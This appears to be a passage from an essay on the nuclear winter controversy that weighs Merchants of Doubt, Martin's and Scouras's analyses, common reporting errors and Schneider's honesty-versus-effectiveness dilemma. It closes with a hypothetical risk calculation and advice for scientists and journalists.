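Keeping quiet would not necessarily have left the public better informed, as the earlier case of the ozone layer shows. In the mid-1970s, researchers warned that a nuclear war could badly damage the layer, but they ran no large publicity campaign and the press paid little attention. In 1981 the journalist Jonathan Schell brought the idea to a wide audience, arguing in *The New Yorker* that nuclear war could cause human extinction, mainly through the loss of ozone. By then, Martin writes, that claim had lost most of its basis because the superpowers had replaced many of their largest bombs with smaller ones. Scientists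 later found that soot could destroy ozone by another route.

The ozone case also weakens the charge that the research was propaganda from the start. *Nuclear Winter Hysterics*, a reader's letter in The Scientist, described Crutzen and Birks's 1982 paper as a popularised study meant to support the movement against nuclear weapons. But Crutzen and Birks found no significant loss of ozone in the war they studied, which undercut an argument the peace movement had taken from Schell. Researchers who only wanted to help the movement would have had little reason to publish that result.

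Waiting for certainty would also have been a poor choice. Scouras and colleagues warn that it could lead to "perpetual inaction", and the amount of smoke is still disputed after four decades. Sagan and his colleagues had good reason to publicise a serious possibility, but they were wrong to let its most severe version represent the whole finding.

### Did interested critics manufacture the doubt?

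The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway put more of the blame on the critics in their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). *From nuclear winter to climate change* (Oreskes, 2015) describes the strategy of the three physicists who founded the George C. Marshall Institute. They argued that scientists had not reached a consensus, so the media should give dissenters equal time. They first used this argument to defend President Reagan's missile shield, then to challenge nuclear winter and later research on global warming.

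The Fairness Doctrine of 1949 required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Oreskes and Conway argue that this kind of balance became a bias when it gave a few people outside a field as much attention as the many scientists working in it. A viewer who saw one scientist on each side could easily conclude that the profession was evenly split.

Nuclear winter fits this account less well than tobacco does, because many of the doubts were genuine. Joyce Penner's review of the smoke estimates was real science, and so were Thompson and Schneider's milder results. Oreskes's description of the later disputes in her story, as "political opposition being camouflaged" as scientific dissent, does not fit this work. Oreskes and Conway acknowledge that the estimates changed. In a passage reproduced by the study guide LitCharts, they write that scientists broadly agreed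 on significant climatic effects, "whether it was a freeze or a chill", and that the technical debate had reached "closure". The claim of closure is too strong, since researchers had not settled how much smoke a war would produce.

The motive Oreskes proposes does not fit well either. She argues that the physicists rejected evidence of market failures, such as pollution, because it might justify government regulation. But nuclear winter is not a market failure, and the missile shield was a huge government programme. In the *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (Hamblin, Weart and colleagues, 2011), the historian Spencer Weart offers background that fits better. He traces a political split among American physicists to the decision to build the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s, and says later disputes over fallout, missile defence and Vietnam deepened it. He calls *Merchants of Doubt* "a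 prosecutor's case", though a convincing one.

Another reviewer, Ronald Doel, suggests treating such disputes as disagreements about which risks matter most. On that view, a physicist who feared a Soviet attack more than a change in the climate could honestly demand strong evidence before giving up the missile shield. This explains why someone might sincerely make misleading arguments, though it does not excuse them.

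Mark Carey raises a broader objection in the same collection. He accepts the book's main conclusions but notes that it describes political and economic pressures only on the doubters, which may leave readers thinking that such pressures didn't affect other scientists.

### Did politics shape both sides?

Martin had already examined both sides in 1988 and found that many of the leading figures had taken similar positions in earlier disputes. Ehrlich had long warned about damage to the environment, notably in *The Population Bomb*. John Maddox, who edited *Nature* and published several cautionary comments on nuclear winter, was a long-standing critic of environmental doomsday predictions. P. Goldsmith, who worked on an effect that would make nuclear winter milder, had earlier been on a team that played down the environmental effects of Concorde. Martin thought this history helped explain which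 problems they chose and how they handled uncertainty, though he did not think it made any of them wrong.

He also explained that neither side would admit to political influence because scientific findings carry more weight in a policy dispute if they seem independent of politics. Each side therefore presented its own work as pure science and accused the other of having an agenda. The critics mostly attacked the assumptions of existing models and did not build their own, which made it easy to show that the results were uncertain but much harder to show what the right answer was.

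Martin's approach cannot show how cold the world would get, and he says openly that he is not trying to judge which scientific claims are correct. Political loyalties also did not reliably predict the results. Thompson and Schneider made their own side's forecast milder, while scientists at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, found the strongest reason to expect a longer winter. Besides the hawks and doves, Rueter and Kalil identify a "pragmatic Center" of analysts who took a more flexible view of nuclear strategy.

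Martin's most useful point for journalists is that both sides assumed worse effects would make a stronger case for disarmament. He replied that blast, heat and fallout were already more than enough reason to avoid a nuclear war. If he was right, the two sides were partly arguing about temperature instead of weapons, and a journalist who treats the latest temperature estimate as deciding the policy question accepts their assumption without examining it.

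### Did advocacy cost the field its credibility?

Scouras and colleagues found that scientists' and policy analysts' positions on nuclear winter closely matched their positions on nuclear weapons. They trace the "unfortunate commingling of science and politics" to Sagan's *Parade* article and say it gave some officials "a ready excuse to ignore the scientific conclusions". Sagan also lost support among his colleagues, some of whom, according to Smithsonian magazine, resented him for using his fame for advocacy.

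Researchers continued to combine climate modelling with arguments for disarmament. Scouras and colleagues cite a 2013 study of an India–Pakistan war, by Stenke and others, that called the delegitimisation of nuclear weapons "the best insurance" against such a catastrophe. Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons funded the study. A reader who distrusts the disarmament movement will probably also distrust the temperature estimates in such a paper, even if the climate model is sound.

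But the nuclear powers did not change their plans in response to either Sagan or the more restrained SCOPE study of 1985. That international study avoided spelling out what its findings meant for policy, although its chairman, Sir Frederick Warner, said that anyone who could read it without drawing policy conclusions was "making a big mistake". Scouras and colleagues themselves note that most of the scientists stayed out of politics.

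Officials may also have had a strategic reason for silence. If the United States publicised the danger, its enemies might conclude that it was too afraid of the consequences to use its own weapons, which would weaken deterrence. That worry would apply however neutral the scientists were. *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (2023), a companion essay by the same three authors published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a "disturbing dissonance" between scientists who call nuclear winter a dire threat and a government that has ignored them. Advocacy made the science easier to dismiss, but there is little evidence that the scientists' silence would have changed policy.

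### Three errors in reporting

Journalists could have avoided some of the confusion. A common error is to treat a lower central estimate as a refutation. In 1986 Russell Seitz declared the theory finished, although Thompson and Schneider's model still had land in the middle latitudes cooling by some 10 to 15 °C in July. To refute the theory, researchers would have had to show that the cooling would be negligible for any plausible amount of smoke, which nobody had done.

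Reporters also tend to give one number where a study gives a range. Penner's 1986 estimates of absorption optical depth, excluding the main oil stocks, ran from 0.2 to 4.2. With the sun overhead, 82% of sunlight escapes absorption at the low end and 1.5% at the high end. A reporter who wanted a single figure might take the midpoint, 2.2, and write that 11% of the light gets through. Another might take the geometric mean, 0.92, and write 40%. Both choices are defensible, but readers of either report would not learn that the estimates ranged from mild dimming to near darkness.

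Readers can also misunderstand a number reported without its conditions. Martin notes that people often misread the 100 Mt TTAPS attack as 100 bombs on 100 cities. The scenario assumed 1,000 bombs, with fires burning the centres of a vast number of cities.

The other error is to treat a dispute over the size of an effect as a dispute over whether it exists. When CBS contrasted "nuclear winter" with "nuclear fall" in 1986, viewers could easily miss that both groups of scientists expected serious cooling. The headline of Ross's 2025 article, which described scientists as "divided" over how nuclear war would affect the climate, could mislead in the same way. Scientists disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but a reader who saw only the headline might think they doubted whether smoke could cool the ground at all.

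For a small war, however, the plausible outcomes include no climate effect. When the Livermore team simulated a hundred fires with little fuel, it found no average change in the global climate. A reporter therefore needs to say what kind of war the scientists are arguing about.

### What a lower estimate does to the risk

A large revision can leave most of a risk in place. Suppose new research halves the most likely cooling after a nuclear war, from 20 °C to 10 °C, but 20 °C remains possible.

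| Cooling | Deaths from hunger | Probability before the revision | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 0.5 billion | 10% | 30% |
| 10 °C | 2 billion | 30% | 50% |
| 20 °C | 4 billion | 60% | 20% |

The expected number of deaths is the sum of each outcome's deaths multiplied by its probability:

- Before: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.05 billion
- After: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.95 billion

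The estimate of the most likely cooling has halved, but expected deaths have fallen by only 36%, to 1.95 billion. The severe outcome now has a one-in-five chance but accounts for 41% of those expected deaths. Someone who never heard of the revision would overestimate expected deaths by 1.1 billion, while someone who took it as a refutation, and so expected no deaths, would underestimate them by the full 1.95 billion.

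The result depends on how quickly harm rises with cooling, and harm could well rise faster than temperature falls. One participant in a discussion of *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly guessed that cooling of 1 to 2 °C would be about 100 times less bad than cooling of more than 10 °C. If each doubling of the cooling quadruples the deaths, so that the three outcomes kill 0.25, 1 and 4 billion people, the revision halves the expected deaths, from about 2.7 to 1.4 billion. The severe outcome then accounts for 58% of the expected deaths, so a report that gives only the most likely outcome leaves out most of the danger.

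These figures assume that the war happens. If its chance is 1% a year, the revision lowers the expected deaths in the original example from 30.5 million a year to 19.5 million. Halving the chance of war as well would lower them to just under 10 million. People may therefore have had good reason to worry less about nuclear winter after the Cold War, even if they were wrong to think that science had refuted it.

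Such a calculation is only as reliable as its probabilities. No climate model can produce the 20% in the table, because that figure depends partly on targets and fuel, so a scientist who gave one would be making a judgement. The calculation is least reliable when it multiplies an enormous harm by a tiny, guessed probability, as in Sagan's comparison of extinction with a lesser war.

### Schneider on honesty and effectiveness

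Stephen Schneider, who had helped to lower the estimates in 1986, described the pressures on scientists in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine about global warming. He said that scientists must tell the whole truth, including every doubt, but that as people they also want to reduce the risk of disaster, which requires public support and therefore media coverage. In his view, this pushes them towards frightening scenarios and simple statements with few caveats. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", which he hoped meant "being both".

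Critics often quoted the passage without its ending. In March 1996 Julian Simon, a critic of environmental pessimism, wrote in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society, that Schneider had advised scientists to consider "stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue had gone to print. Schneider (1996) replied that he had been objecting to journalism that leaves no time for caveats or for the full range of threats.

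The full quotation supports him, but his wording was unfortunate. He said that "we have to" offer frightening scenarios, which a reader could take as a recommendation. His last sentence rules out that reading, but in it he only expresses a hope and does not explain how to fulfil it.

Schneider suggested two remedies elsewhere, and the nuclear winter episode shows how hard they are to apply. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. "Nuclear autumn" fairly described the average temperatures in his own results, but many people took it only as reassurance. He also recommended that scientists write at several levels, from short articles to full books, so that interested readers could find the caveats. Sagan did this, with articles in *Parade*, *Foreign Affairs* and *Science*. But the most detailed accounts were published late or not at all, so readers could not fully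 check the claim.

His most practical advice was to treat what can happen, how likely it is, and what to do about it as separate questions. Scientists can help answer the first two, but the third also depends on values. He urged them to say which of their probabilities come from data and which are personal judgements. Sagan's warhead threshold would have been less misleading if Sagan had made that distinction when presenting it.

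### Practices that would help

Experiments suggest that scientists lose little trust when they express uncertainty in numbers, although they may fear that the public will stop trusting them if they admit it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested several ways of presenting uncertain figures, including in a trial on the BBC News website. A numerical range lowered people's trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it more. The figures were on subjects such as unemployment and migration, so the result may not fully apply to forecasts of catastrophe. It still favours writing "10 to 20 °C" over "about 15 °C, though this is uncertain".

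Correcting an earlier result need not ruin a scientist's reputation either. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek surveyed American adults, students and researchers for *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016). Respondents judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and reacted to new evidence than by whether their first result proved true. The survey described imaginary scientists who had no organised opponents, so a real correction might do more damage. Even so, TTAPS would probably have done their reputations little harm by saying plainly in 1990 that they had dropped the claim about a 100 Mt war and explaining why the main danger remained.

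A scientist announcing a catastrophic risk should publish the technical work no later than the press release, and should give the range of estimates and the assumed war scenario alongside the headline figure. When the estimate changes, the old and new figures should measure the same thing, which the headline figures of 1983 and 1990 did not. Saying in advance which findings would raise or lower the estimate would also help a later revision look like the expected result of research.

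Outside review matters more than usual in a small field. Scouras and colleagues, all physicists, found the papers hard to evaluate because authors sometimes stated key assumptions about fuel and smoke height only in earlier studies. They worry that the only people competent to review a new paper may belong to the same small group as its authors. They recommend competing analyses, which could expose a bias that reviewers share with the authors.

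Reporters can't check a climate model, but they can ask a few questions that would have prevented much of the confusion:

- Which part of the estimate changed: the amount of smoke, its height, or the climate's response to it?
- What are the old and new ranges, in the same units and for the same season and region?
- If the lower estimate is right, what happens to harvests?
- What amount of cooling does the critic expect, and for which war?
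- Who paid for the work, and what policies do the scientists on each side support?

Asking the critic for their own estimate is especially useful when a programme invites one scientist from each side. If one expects 10 °C of cooling and the other 20 °C, the audience can see that both expect a disaster. If the critic expects no cooling, the reporter can ask what would happen to the smoke.
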